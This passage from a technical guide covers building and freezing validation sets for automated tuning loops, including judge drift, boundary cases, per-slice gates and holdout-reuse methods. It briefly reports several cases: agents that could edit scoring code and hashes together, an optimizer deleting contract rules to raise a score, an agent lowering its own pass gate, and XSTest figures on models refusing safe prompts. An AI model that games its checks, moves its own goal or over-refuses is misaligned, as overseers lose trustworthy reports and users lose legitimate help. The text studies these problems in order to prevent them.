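Even the mildest of these changes can distort a tuning run. If the judge becomes more lenient halfway through, the next candidate is likely to win whether or not it is better. The judge's model and prompt both need to stay fixed, since rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored Mistral-Small 3.2's ability to discriminate but had no effect on version 3.1.

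A developer can't assume that a newer judge is stricter and adjust for that. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that all five version updates it tested changed how severely the judge marked, in no consistent direction. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested judges of search results, found that newer versions were not consistently better. A developer therefore usually loses little by waiting until the end of a run to upgrade the judge.

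Anyone who stores the weights of an open-weight judge can keep using the same judge indefinitely, but a company can change a judge it hosts without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects such changes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the current judge regrades at regular intervals. The items and labels never change, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another, the method identified a judge change in all 60 runs.

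Checking repeatedly can also cause false alarms. On the same anchors, an ordinary significance test repeated after every new grade raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li uses a test whose error rate holds no matter how often someone checks the results.

### How to freeze it

Keeping a validation set fixed starts before the first training run. Once models have scores, whoever edits the set can see which examples each model fails, and even an honest edit may then favor one model. Pioneer Agent builds its validation set first when it trains a new model. Wahi's loop splits its cases once at the start of each run and keeps that split until the end.

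Next, a program computes a hash of each file in the harness and saves the list. Changing a single label in a file changes that file's hash. The developer gives the collection a version number and records it with every score, as in "94.0% on version 1." *ROSE* (2026), a method for judging whether a model has turned a question into the right database query, includes the judge's name and release month in the name of the score. Xiao's results also record the software version, the retry policy and hashes of the checking code.

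The files and hashes should then go somewhere the agent can read only as far as its task requires, and can't write at all. A hash reveals a change but doesn't prevent one, and an agent that can edit both the scoring code and the list of hashes can make them match. (An agent may do this on purpose, which is a separate problem from keeping track of honest changes.)

The harness can check most of the list with little compute by rescoring one saved model at the start of each run. If the outputs involve no randomness, the score should match the old one exactly, and otherwise it should fall within the usual variation between runs. A larger difference means something has changed, possibly something nobody thought to hash.

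### When the frozen set is wrong

A hash can show that the harness hasn't changed since last month, but not that it was correct then. Wahi describes two errors that remained while a loop optimized against them.

The first occurred in an early version of the loop that tuned a judge of software code. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions, and in one round it replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings, and the parser silently filled in a 3, the middle of the five-point scale, for every quality. The average distance from the reference ratings then fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the instructions with no rubric.

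A constant answer can have a lower average error than a judge's scores when those scores are noisy or biased. Suppose people rate five directories 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 3, 4, 3 and 5. The judge is off by 1.0 on average. Answering 3 every time is off by 0.6, even though it gives no information about which directory is best.

Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, but the paper also counts the incident among 13 bad changes that automatic checks stopped. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Either way, the parser did exactly what its code specified, so comparing hashes would have found nothing. The harness should have recorded each missing rating as a failure and reported the total, because a jump from no parsing failures to a failure on every rating would have been obvious.

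Strict parsing can cause the opposite error by giving a good candidate a score of zero. In another of Wahi's runs, new instructions led an agent to return its findings as a list when the scoring code required a single object. The scoring code crashed, even though the classifications were correct. Wahi's loop now applies each change provisionally and checks that the output format is the same before scoring.

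The second error was in the labels. Human reviewers had marked contract clauses that broke company policy, and a program converted their feedback into labels. The program looked for specific text in each record and, if that text was missing, labeled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses therefore counted as compliant. When the AI system reviewing the contracts correctly pointed out the missing clauses, the harness scored this as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the rules about tax clauses from the system's instructions, which raised the score but made the system worse at its job.

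Used once, the wrong label would have made one score slightly too low, but in a loop it changed what the system was built to do. Correcting the label and rescoring the final model would reveal the damage but not undo it, because every later version derives from one without the tax rules. The developer also has to rescore the versions the loop discarded, or go back to the last version from before the deletion.

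A fixed validation set has to allow corrections, but the way people look for errors can bias those corrections. On CLINC150, a benchmark for classifying user requests, Pioneer Agent examined the last three failures and found that one, a question about today's weather, was wrongly labeled as asking how long a replacement card takes. Atreja and colleagues report 99.3% with this item and 99.6% without it, so readers can choose which score to use. But checking only the failures finds only the label errors that lower the model's score.

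Suppose 10 of 500 labels are wrong. The filter gives the true answer on six of these messages, which the harness marks as errors, and agrees with the wrong label on the other four. Correcting only the six adds 1.2 points to the score, while correcting all ten adds 0.4. A reviewer should therefore also check messages the harness marked as correct, preferably without seeing any model's answers.

### When the world changes

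A deployed model receives new kinds of input that an older validation set won't contain. Pioneer Agent's production mode handles this by updating the evaluation set as new failures appear in the logs. It also keeps a regression set, a sample of requests that the deployed model already handled correctly.

A model could learn the latest failures and forget the ones it learned before. To prevent this, once a candidate reaches the gate on the current evaluation set, the system also scores it on the set from the round before. On each set, the candidate may get at most two previously correct examples wrong. (Another passage in the paper rejects a candidate at two, so it isn't clear whether exactly two is acceptable.)

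This check can catch a repair that breaks many of the last round's repairs. But it permits some losses, so it doesn't guarantee that performance never decreases from one round to the next, although Atreja and colleagues write that it does. A model may lose two examples in every round, and if each round counts only the examples the latest model gets right, it could lose 20 over ten rounds. The system also checks back only one round, so if old failures ever drop out of the evaluation set, they can return unnoticed.

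Small samples are another weakness. On CLINC150, the regression set had 198 requests, drawn from 2,546 that the old model had handled correctly. If a new model broke 2% of the 2,546, or about 51 requests, and the 198 were a random sample, it would still pass about one time in four if two losses were allowed, and about one time in eleven if only one were. The actual candidate lost one of the 198, which is compatible with a true loss of up to about 2.8%, or 70 requests. Running this small classifier on all 2,546 would have removed the uncertainty for very little money.

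The check also doesn't make scores from different rounds comparable. A score of 0.97 may be harder or easier to reach on this month's failures than on last month's. Atreja and colleagues used a better method for their own benchmark of simulated logs, which arrived in three stages, each noisier than the last. They scored every checkpoint on the held-out logs from all three stages combined. On one set of math problems, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2%, measured on the same test for every checkpoint.

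Outside a simulation, a developer doesn't have next year's logs, but can make the same comparison later by saving each model and scoring the old ones on the new logs when they arrive.

### When the agent moves the goal

The score gate should also stay fixed because it determines whether a score is high enough for the agent to stop. Pioneer Agent is allowed to lower its own 0.96 gate when it judges the remaining errors unfixable, which is why it could stop at 48.6% on TriviaQA.

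Stopping there was sensible because another thousand steps would probably have wasted money. Lowering the gate also did not change the 48.6%, so anyone can still compare it with other results on the same questions.

Pioneer Agent uses one number to decide both when to stop searching and whether the model is good enough. The agent can reasonably decide when to stop based on what it has tried. But whether the model is good enough depends on how much its errors would harm the people who will use it, and the agent has no special information about that. In production mode, a model that meets the lowered gate and passes the regression check becomes the new candidate for deployment.

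A safer rule would let the agent stop at any point but require it to report the result against the original gate, for example "stopped at 0.486, gate 0.96 not met." The owner could still accept the model, with the agent's diagnosis as one reason. That diagnosis also needs checking, because an agent that has run out of ideas may also conclude that the remaining errors can't be fixed.

A gate with a fixed threshold can become stricter or more lenient when the judge model changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of two judge models, Claude Opus and Gemini, review the same conference submissions. The later version's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower for one model and 53 lower for the other. The study recommends checking any threshold against current human decisions for each new version of the judge. Pioneer Agent applies its 0.96 gate to a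 judge's scores on text-generation tasks, so the threshold is meaningful for those tasks only if the judge is named.

### Fixed or fresh

Even if a validation set has no errors and the data it represents never changes, it eventually has to be replaced. Each time a score on the set guides a choice, the set becomes a slightly less reliable measure, for the reasons given earlier about picking the best score. A fresh set doesn't have this problem, but scores on it can't be compared with those already in the log.

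Developers usually number the versions of a validation set and rescore old models on each new one. When version 2 of the spam set is ready, the developer scores the current filter and a few earlier ones on it before the loop uses it to make any choices. This is the fairest comparison between the filters because none of them has been selected using version 2 yet. A month later, many rounds of selection on version 2 will have given the newest filters an advantage over the older ones.

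How much work it takes to rescore the old models depends on what changed. If the developer corrected a label, the metric or the parser and saved every model's outputs, the program only has to recompute the scores. A new judge has to grade the saved outputs. If there are new messages, the developer has to run the old models on them, and so must have kept those models.

The old scores stay in the log under their old version number. *ROSE* follows this rule when it changes its judge, and it changes the judge only if the new one agrees better with expert judgments on all four of its measures. Xiao recommends that anyone who repairs a benchmark publish its hashes from before and after the repair, list the affected results, and state whether each earlier entry is retired, rerun or kept for diagnosis only.

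Sometimes an old model is no longer available, for example because a company has withdrawn it. Test designers have long had the same problem with exams, since last year's students won't sit this year's paper. They keep some questions the same and use them to link the two. In the Rasch model, a standard tool for this, a model with ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

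$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

The shared items, or anchors, have known difficulties, so the new models' results on them show how able the models are. The models' results on the new items then show how hard those items are. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed anchor set this way to place newly generated test items on an existing scale. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) links time periods through anchors and states the necessary assumption that the anchors as a group have not changed.

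That assumption is doubtful in a tuning loop, because the anchors are the items the loop has used longest. If the agent has overfitted to them, new models will look more able than they are. When those models then do worse on fresh items, the calculation will overestimate how hard the fresh items are, which hides the overfitting those items could have revealed. Scoring the old models again avoids this and is the better choice whenever they still exist.

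A person or a program separate from the agent, with no information about which model would benefit, should approve each new version of the validation set. The agent is often the first to notice a wrong label, so it should be able to propose a correction and give its reasons. Collecting proposals and applying the approved ones between runs keeps the set fixed during each run. The agent's instructions also need to state the rules that the approving program enforces. In Wahi's system, the written instructions allowed three new examples per change, but the automatic check rejected any change with more than one, and two of the logged rejections were for exceeding that limit.

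## Building positive, negative and boundary cases

A validation set that is fixed and kept out of training can still fail to test something the model has to do. A tuning loop improves whatever the set measures, so if the set lacks some kind of input, the model can get worse at handling it while the score rises. Whoever builds the set has to decide beforehand which kinds of mistake it must catch.

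### Three slices

Atreja and colleagues have Pioneer Agent build its validation set from three slices:

- positive cases, which are correct input-output pairs covering the full range of labels
- negative cases, which are inputs that should not trigger any label
- boundary cases, which are pairs of easily confused inputs on either side of the line between two answers

CLINC150, the benchmark from one of Pioneer Agent's production runs, has examples of all three. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a collection of 23,700 short requests to a virtual assistant. Most belong to one of 150 intents, the actions the assistant supports. "Switch the language setting over to german" is a positive case for the intent of changing the language. "How are my sports teams doing" is a negative case, labeled out-of-scope,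 because no intent covers it. A request to change the language and a request to translate something form a boundary pair if they use nearly the same words.

A boundary case has a correct label, so it could also count as positive or negative. The builder should put each item in only one slice, so that a low score on a slice points to one kind of problem.

When the model writes text instead of choosing a label, Pioneer Agent replaces the negative cases with adversarial inputs, such as ill-posed questions and requests from outside the domain. These are a close equivalent, since a good model should not answer them in the normal way. It replaces the boundary cases with problems that need several steps of reasoning or careful handling of unusual conditions. These are a weaker substitute, because a hard problem doesn't show whether the model noticed the one detail that decides the answer.

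Pairs can show this for written answers too. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to questions about short passages so that the correct answer changed, such as replacing "shortest" with "longest" or swapping the dates of two events. They call the edited examples made from one original a contrast set.

### What a missing slice allows

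A validation set needs both positive and negative cases, because a model can get a perfect score on either kind alone by always giving the same answer. For example, a spam filter that lets every message through makes no mistakes if the set contains no spam, and one that marks every message as spam makes none if the set contains only spam.

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) guarded against both when they tested whether language models refuse too many requests. They wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They then edited these slightly to produce 200 unsafe prompts, such as one about killing a person, because a model that complied with everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts alone. One Mistral model came close to this, fully or partly refusing only 4 of the 250 safe prompts but complying with even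 the most unsafe prompts. Llama 2 with its original system prompt had the opposite fault, fully refusing 38% of the safe prompts and partly refusing another 22%.

A tuning loop can drift into these extremes even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. If the validation set contains only spam, every change that makes the filter more likely to label messages as spam raises the score or leaves it unchanged, so the loop keeps the change. In Pioneer Agent's spam run, the examples added to catch missed spam caused new false alarms. The agent noticed because its validation set also contained legitimate messages, and it responded by adding harder legitimate examples. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same problem for developers without good tests, who fix one failure and create others.

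Boundary cases catch shortcuts that work on ordinary inputs. In the CLINC150 run, questions about a flight's status and about the wait for a replacement card often began with "how long." The model got 40 of the flight questions and 26 of the card questions wrong, and it put 39 and 23 of these, respectively, under the general "time" intent. A validation set with many ordinary time questions and few of these flight and card questions would have rewarded the shortcut.

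Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found larger gaps of this kind with CheckList, their method for testing one language skill at a time. One of their models, based on BERT, was 91.1% accurate at judging whether two questions in a standard dataset mean the same thing, but it failed 98% of the tests in which the questions differed only in using "before" or "after," such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10 p.m.

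### A passing average with a failing slice

Having all three slices doesn't help much if the loop looks only at the overall score. Suppose a validation set has 700 positive, 200 negative and 100 boundary cases, and a classifier gets 100%, 100% and 65% of them right. Its overall score is

$$0.7 \times 100\% + 0.2 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 65\% = 96.5\%.$$

This passes Pioneer Agent's default gate of 0.96, which applies to the whole set. But if each boundary case is a choice between two labels, guessing would get 50%, so the classifier has learned little about the difference.

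If a slice makes up a share $w$ of the set and the model is perfect on everything else, it can pass a gate $g$ with an accuracy on that slice as low as

$$1 - \frac{1-g}{w}.$$

With a gate of 0.96, a model that gets every other case right can score as low as 60% on a slice that makes up 10% of the set and still pass. It can fail a slice completely and still pass if that slice makes up less than 4% of the set.

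CLINC150's validation set contains 3,000 supported requests and 100 out-of-scope ones, so a classifier that gets every supported request right and never recognizes an out-of-scope one would score 96.8%. The same classifier would score only 81.8% on the test set, which has 4,500 supported and 1,000 out-of-scope requests.

Real classifiers have the same bias. Larson and colleagues trained a BERT classifier that was 96.9% accurate on supported requests but recognized only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. Even with extra out-of-scope training data, the best system they tried recognized only 66% of them. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which sorts texts into categories, keeps the out-of-scope requests as a "none" class and names two earlier studies that discarded them.

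Averages can also make opposite faults look alike. Shang and colleagues tested their policy guard for AI agents, and several others, on equal numbers of violating and compliant episodes. PolicyGuard-4B let 32.5% of the violating episodes through and wrongly blocked 2.8% of the compliant ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 let 15.0% through and wrongly blocked 28.4%. Their average accuracies, 82% and 78%, don't show that PolicyGuard-4B is too lenient and Phi-4 too strict.

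The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each slice and pass the model only if it meets all of them. The thresholds don't have to be equal. Larson and colleagues care most about out-of-scope requests that a classifier mistakes for supported ones, because the assistant then does something completely wrong. If the classifier mistakes a supported request for an out-of-scope one, the assistant only asks the user to try again.

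A slice's average score can also hide a weak spot. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, but 13 of those were among the 25 prompts about the private details of fictional characters. Gardner and colleagues recommend labeling each edited example with the difficulty it tests, which makes such clusters easy to find.

### Building a set for two confusable intents

In the CLINC150 run, Pioneer Agent found that the model confused requests to change the language with requests to translate, with 25 errors in each direction. A developer could build a validation set that tests this distinction as follows.

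**The developer writes a labeling rule.** The rule might be that a request belongs to "change language" if the user wants the assistant to use another language from now on, and to "translate" if the user wants particular words put into another language. The rule should also cover the ambiguous cases the developer can think of. For example, "Say that again in french" belongs to "translate" because it concerns one sentence.

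**Positive cases** should be ordinary requests, written by many people, for every intent the classifier supports. Larson and colleagues first asked crowd workers what they would say to an assistant and grouped the answers into intents. They then collected more by asking workers to rephrase requests or respond to described situations. Their validation set has 20 requests for each intent.

**Negative cases should resemble real requests**, because otherwise the classifier can reject them by style alone. Larson and colleagues therefore collected out-of-scope requests with the same kinds of crowdsourcing tasks they used for in-scope ones. They based the prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, and took at most four requests from each prompt. They also kept requests that workers had written for a supported intent but that matched no supported intent.

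Only about 69% of the requests that workers were asked to write as out of scope actually were, so someone who knows all the supported intents has to check each request before labeling it. For the language example, good negative cases include "find me a spanish class nearby" and "what do people speak in belgium," if no other intent covers them.

Users also send unexpected requests. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five people who build applications on language models. These developers reported that customers try anything, out of curiosity or to probe the system's limits, so the developers' tests for applications such as banking chatbots include irrelevant and nonsensical messages. The tests check both whether the system declines and how it does so.

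**Make minimally different pairs.** The developer takes a request and makes the smallest natural edit that changes its correct label:

| Change language | Translate |
|---|---|
| change the language to spanish | change the sentence to spanish |
| put your replies in french | put this reply in french |
| say everything in german from now on | say everything is fine in german |

The pairs must not introduce a new shortcut. If the word "language" appeared only in the left column, a classifier could look for that word and ignore the rest. Adding "how do you say change the language in spanish," a translation request, prevents this. Shang and colleagues applied the same principle to their guards. Every violating action in their tests uses a tool that the policy permits, so a guard can't find violations just by looking for forbidden tools.

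Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because the examples would then reflect that model's quirks. But they allow trying a model on a few early examples to learn which distinctions deserve attention. Pioneer Agent's list of confused intents can serve the same purpose.

**Variants that should not change the answer are worth adding.** CheckList calls these invariance tests. For example, replacing "spanish" with "korean" or adding a typo should leave the intent the same. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in messages to airlines, three commercial sentiment-detection systems changed their answers in 7% to 21% of cases.

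CheckList can also fill in templates automatically. Five sentence patterns and 20 languages give 100 requests, but not 100 independent tests, because a classifier that fails on one language will often fail on the others.

The developer should therefore group each original with all its edits and variants into a family, and count the family as correct only if every answer is right. Gardner and colleagues call the share of correct families contrast consistency. A classifier that always answers "translate" gets half of the items in the table right but none of the pairs. One that guesses at random between the two intents gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

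Gardner and colleagues tested a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, on pairs of sentences like "we ate spaghetti with forks" and "we ate spaghetti with meatballs." The task was to identify whether the last phrase describes the eating or the spaghetti. The parser was right on 46.0% of the edited sentences, but it got both the original and the edit right in only 17.3% of pairs. Its answers mostly depended on certain words in the sentence, not on the last phrase, which determines the correct answer. A model that classified film reviews did much better, with 93.8% of the originals right, 84.2% of the edits, and both in 77.8% of pairs.

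**People other than the writer should check the labels.** They should see the rule and the request, but not the writer's label or any model's answer. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves this way on four of their datasets, and nobody answered examples they had written. On film reviews, people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so unclear edits can't explain the model's loss of 9.6 points. On a dataset about what pronouns and names refer to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so part of the model's loss may come from harder or less clear edits.

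The checkers' agreement rate also indicates a reasonable passing score for the model. If careful people agree with the boundary labels only 90% of the time, a model that agrees with them 96% of the time may have learned the labeler's habits as well as the task.

Suppose two checkers disagree about how to label "can you do spanish." The developer should look at the rule first, because it may not cover the case. If adding a sentence to the rule settles the dispute, the developer should relabel every item the new sentence affects. If the request itself has two meanings, the developer should move it to a separate list that doesn't count toward the gate.

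Shang and colleagues discarded test cases that failed human review. This is simpler, but it leaves only cases clear enough to pass, so a score on them may overstate how well the guard handles unclear ones. Publishing the number of removed cases lets readers judge how much this matters.

Keeping bad labels is worse. In *successful language model evals*, Wei describes giving up on the Natural Questions benchmark because, when GPT-4 marked an answer differently, the benchmark was more likely to be wrong than the model.

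The developer assigns whole families to training data, the validation set or the sealed test set, and removes near-duplicates that appear in more than one of them. Larson and colleagues kept each crowd worker's supported requests in a single split, and did the same with the out-of-scope requests from each prompt.

Splitting a contrast pair between training and validation can make the score too low or too high. If the classifier trains on "change the language to spanish," it may give the same answer to the nearly identical request for a translation and lose a point it would otherwise have earned. If it trains on many such pairs, it may gain points by learning the particular edits in the validation set without learning the general distinction.

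### How many cases each slice needs

A classifier with a true error rate of $p$ on boundary cases has a probability of $(1-p)^{50}$ of making no mistakes on 50 independent ones. This probability is 0.05 when $p = 5.8\%$, so a perfect score on 50 cases is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. As a rough rule, zero errors in $n$ independent cases are compatible with an error rate of up to $3/n$.

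The table gives this limit for several sizes. The last column shows the most errors a classifier can make for us to conclude, with 95% confidence, that its true error rate is below 4%, the rate a 0.96 gate implies.

| Cases in the slice | Error rate still possible after zero errors | Most errors that still show a rate below 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Even zero errors is not enough |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0 |
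| 200 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 12 |

A reasonable minimum is 200 independent cases in each slice, with every boundary family counted once. With 100, a single error makes the result inconclusive. The boundary slice takes most of the work, but the time is manageable. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most of their datasets, though their grammar examples took about 15 minutes each. At one to three minutes each, turning 200 existing requests into pairs would take between 3 and 10 hours, plus the time to check the labels.

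Wei recommends at least 1,000 examples for a whole evaluation because smaller ones are too noisy. A set with 600 positive cases, 200 negative cases and 200 boundary pairs would meet both minimums.

Even a large validation set can be too small to judge each label separately. CLINC150 has 3,000 validation requests but only 20 per intent, and a model that classifies all 20 correctly could still have an error rate of 14% on that intent. If a mistake on one intent would be especially harmful, that intent needs its own slice of the validation set.

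The limits in the table assume that the model was scored once. In a tuning loop, the winning model may have passed by luck, which is more likely on a small slice. The sealed test set should therefore have the same slices at about the same sizes, so that the final score can show whether the model still passes each gate.

A set built this way contains far more difficult cases than real traffic does, so its overall score doesn't predict how often users will see a mistake. To estimate that, the developer can weight each slice's accuracy $a$ by its share $q$ of real requests:

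$$q_{\text{pos}}\,a_{\text{pos}} + q_{\text{neg}}\,a_{\text{neg}} + q_{\text{boundary}}\,a_{\text{boundary}}.$$

If 90% of real requests are ordinary supported ones, 8% are out of scope and 2% are near a boundary, the classifier that scored 100%, 100% and 65% on those three types would be right on about 99.3% of requests. The shares have to come from a labeled sample of real requests. The result is approximate because hand-made pairs are usually harder than the boundary cases users send.

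Reweighting matters most when the target is rare. Shang and colleagues' final guard stopped about 92% of violating episodes and wrongly blocked 7.5% of compliant ones. On their balanced test set, more than nine in ten blocked episodes were therefore real violations. If only 1% of episodes in actual use were violations, about 89% of the blocked ones would be false alarms.

The weighted figure can't replace the separate gates, because a classifier that is right 99.3% of the time can still confuse changing the language with translating in a third of the close cases.

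### When the agent writes the slices

In Pioneer Agent's cold-start mode, the agent builds the validation set itself. If a task has no public data, a stronger model writes the first examples, so the same model may write both the training and validation sets.

An agent can write many more cases than a person has time for, and building the set before training keeps the set from favoring any one candidate. But the cases may still be easy or mislabeled, and the set may be incomplete.

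An agent asked for boundary cases might write "please translate this sentence into french" and "please change your language setting to french." Each request nearly contains the name of its own label, so a keyword search would get both right, and a boundary slice full of such cases would test almost nothing. Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could write good contrast examples, because it would usually need to be able to do the task already. That objection is weaker now that a large model can write tests for a much smaller one, though the large model still makes mistakes.

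Those mistakes do the most damage when the same model labels both the training and the validation data. Records released by Shang and colleagues show how large the effect could be. A Claude model labeled tool calls as compliant or violating, and a program separately checked the calls it could against the policy's encoded rules. The model had labeled 180 of the 1,095 violations the program found as compliant, but made the opposite mistake on only 11 of the 1,941 calls the program found compliant.

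Suppose someone used these 3,036 calls as a validation set, with the model's labels as the answers. A guard that agreed with the program every time would score 93.7% and fail a 0.96 gate. A guard that copied all of the model's mistakes would score 100% while missing 16% of the violations. The loop would select the worse guard. (Nobody has settled all of these disagreements, so the program may be wrong in some of them.)

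Shang and colleagues avoided this by having a person review every test label. On test scenarios from familiar groups, their guard let through 8.2% of violating episodes when trained on the model's labels and 11.4% when trained on the program's labels. The two runs also generated different training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. But it suggests that imperfect labels are less of a problem in training data than in a validation set, where they determine which model is selected.

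The agent may also overlook some kinds of request entirely. If it doesn't expect people to mix two languages in one sentence, neither set will contain such a sentence, so the score can't reveal the gap. Practitioners told Lee and Kahng that they discovered unexpected cases only after colleagues, testers or early users tried their systems.

Each of these weaknesses needs a different check. To estimate how many of the agent's labels are wrong, a person can label a random sample of the same cases without seeing the agent's labels. In a review of this kind, one person agreed with 98 of 100 test labels from Shang and colleagues. Because the sample was small, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 7%, more than the 4% of errors that a 0.96 gate allows.

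A separate author should write some of the cases from the labeling rule, without seeing the training data, because reviewing the labels won't show whether the cases are too easy. If the classifier scores 98% on the agent's boundary pairs and 80% on the second author's, the agent's pairs are probably too easy. The second author can be another model, ideally from a different company, but a person is safer because models trained on similar text may miss the same kinds of cases.

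Lee and Kahng propose a useful way to divide the work between the system and its user. When a user marks a bad answer, their system generates a few similar cases, and the user labels them. In their workflow these cases join a growing test set, but in a tuning loop they belong in the development portion or the next version of the validation set, because they come from the current system's failures.

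Real requests are the best source of cases that nobody thought of. The developer should draw them at random, because a sample of complaints or logged failures would leave out errors that went unnoticed. If the system has no users yet, a few colleagues who haven't seen the training data can send it requests before the search begins.

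## Limiting what the loop learns from the validation score

Even a well-built validation set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Replacing it often is expensive, so researchers have tried to make each set last longer, mostly by telling the agent less about it. If only a few bits of information about the validation examples influence the final model, its validation score can't be far from its true accuracy.

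### A bound that counts messages

Suppose that everything the agent learns about the validation set during a run fits into one message, and that there are $M$ possible messages. If the training data and random seeds stay the same, each message leads to one final model, so the run can end in at most $M$ different models. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* builds on a bound that takes two steps to derive:

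1. Consider the model that the agent would build after one particular message. The message alone determines this model, whatever the validation examples are, so its score on $n$ examples behaves like a single ordinary measurement. The probability that the score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$.
2. The probability that any of the $M$ scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $M$ times as large. Setting $2Me^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ equal to a chosen failure probability $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

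$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/d)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-d$, all $M$ scores are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values, including the score of the model the agent actually builds. This is the same guarantee as for a fixed list of models, where the list contains every model the run could have produced.

Each extra bit the agent learns from the validation score doubles $M$. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.9 points if the agent learns nothing, 3.3 points if it learns 10 bits and 8.5 points if it learns 100. With 500 examples, the margins are 6.1, 10.3 and 27 points.

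*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that improve the software around other agents, derives formulas for how much each kind of feedback can reveal. The table applies them to 500 validation messages.

| Feedback on each model | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it beat the best so far | 2 | 1 |
| Its score | 501 | 9 |
| Which messages the latest change fixed or broke | up to $3^{500}$ | up to 792 |

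Wang and colleagues' own system gave the agent its validation scores and a list of the tasks it had fixed or broken, but never their content. Over six rounds with 50 validation tasks, such lists can carry hundreds of bits, too many for the bound to be useful. They describe this as a trade-off, since the lists also help the agent learn which edits work on unseen tasks.

In *VHarness-SRSI*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving an agent more information about the validation set. The agent rewrote the software that helps a fixed model answer questions about long videos. They ran this loop nine times at each of three levels of access. When the agent saw only which questions the model got right and some usage statistics, accuracy was 2.0 points higher on the validation set than on unseen questions. When it could also see the questions, the model's working and the video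 frames, the gap was 3.2 points. Software written by people who had not seen the validation data had no gap. This is evidence for hiding the content of the examples, but it doesn't test hiding the scores, because even the most restricted agent saw a result for every question.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. The scoring program stores the best score so far and a margin, such as 5 points. For each new model, it does the following:

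1. It computes the validation score without reporting it.
2. If the score beats the stored best by more than the margin, the program rounds it to a multiple of the margin, then stores and reports it.
3. Otherwise, it reports the old best score again.

The last step blocks the majority-vote attack, in which an agent collects meaningless rules that happen to score slightly above 50%. Under the Ladder, the agent can't identify those rules unless one beats the best score by the full margin. With a 5-point margin, this can happen only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many models the agent submits. A short list of when each new score appeared and what it was therefore captures everything the agent has learned from the validation set.

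With 5,000 examples and ordinary scores, the counting bound limits the error to 29 points after 100 models and 92 points after 1,000. The Ladder, with the best choice of margin, lowers these limits to about 19 and 20 points. In general, the Ladder's error after $k$ models with $n$ examples is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. This bound is still loose, but it hardly grows with the number of models.

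The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. The agent never learns how good its other models are, and because the Ladder doesn't have to estimate their scores, the limit of about $n^2$ adaptive questions does not apply to it.

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it from the data. The new model must win by more than the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores. For right-or-wrong answers, this is approximately the square root of the number of messages on which exactly one of the two filters is right. If there are 20 such messages, the new filter must win by more than $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 messages, so 13 wins to 7 is enough but 12 to 8 is not. The test's significance level is about 15%, which is fairly lenient. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because the agent chose the new filter after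 seeing earlier results, which breaks the test's assumptions.

On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, this version of the Ladder produced rankings very close to Kaggle's own. So the Ladder seems to do little harm to honest competitors, though this competition had little overfitting for it to prevent.

A person can weaken the Ladder's protection by opening many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An agent that starts each night with a new Ladder in effect opens another account each time, so all runs and parallel agents that use a validation set should share one Ladder.

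### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a different method in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, gives the agent an answer from the held-out data only when the training data would mislead it:

1. The program computes the model's average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the program reports the training score. The agent learns only that the scores roughly agree.
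3. If they differ by more, the program reports the held-out score with noise added and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of answers that count against the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

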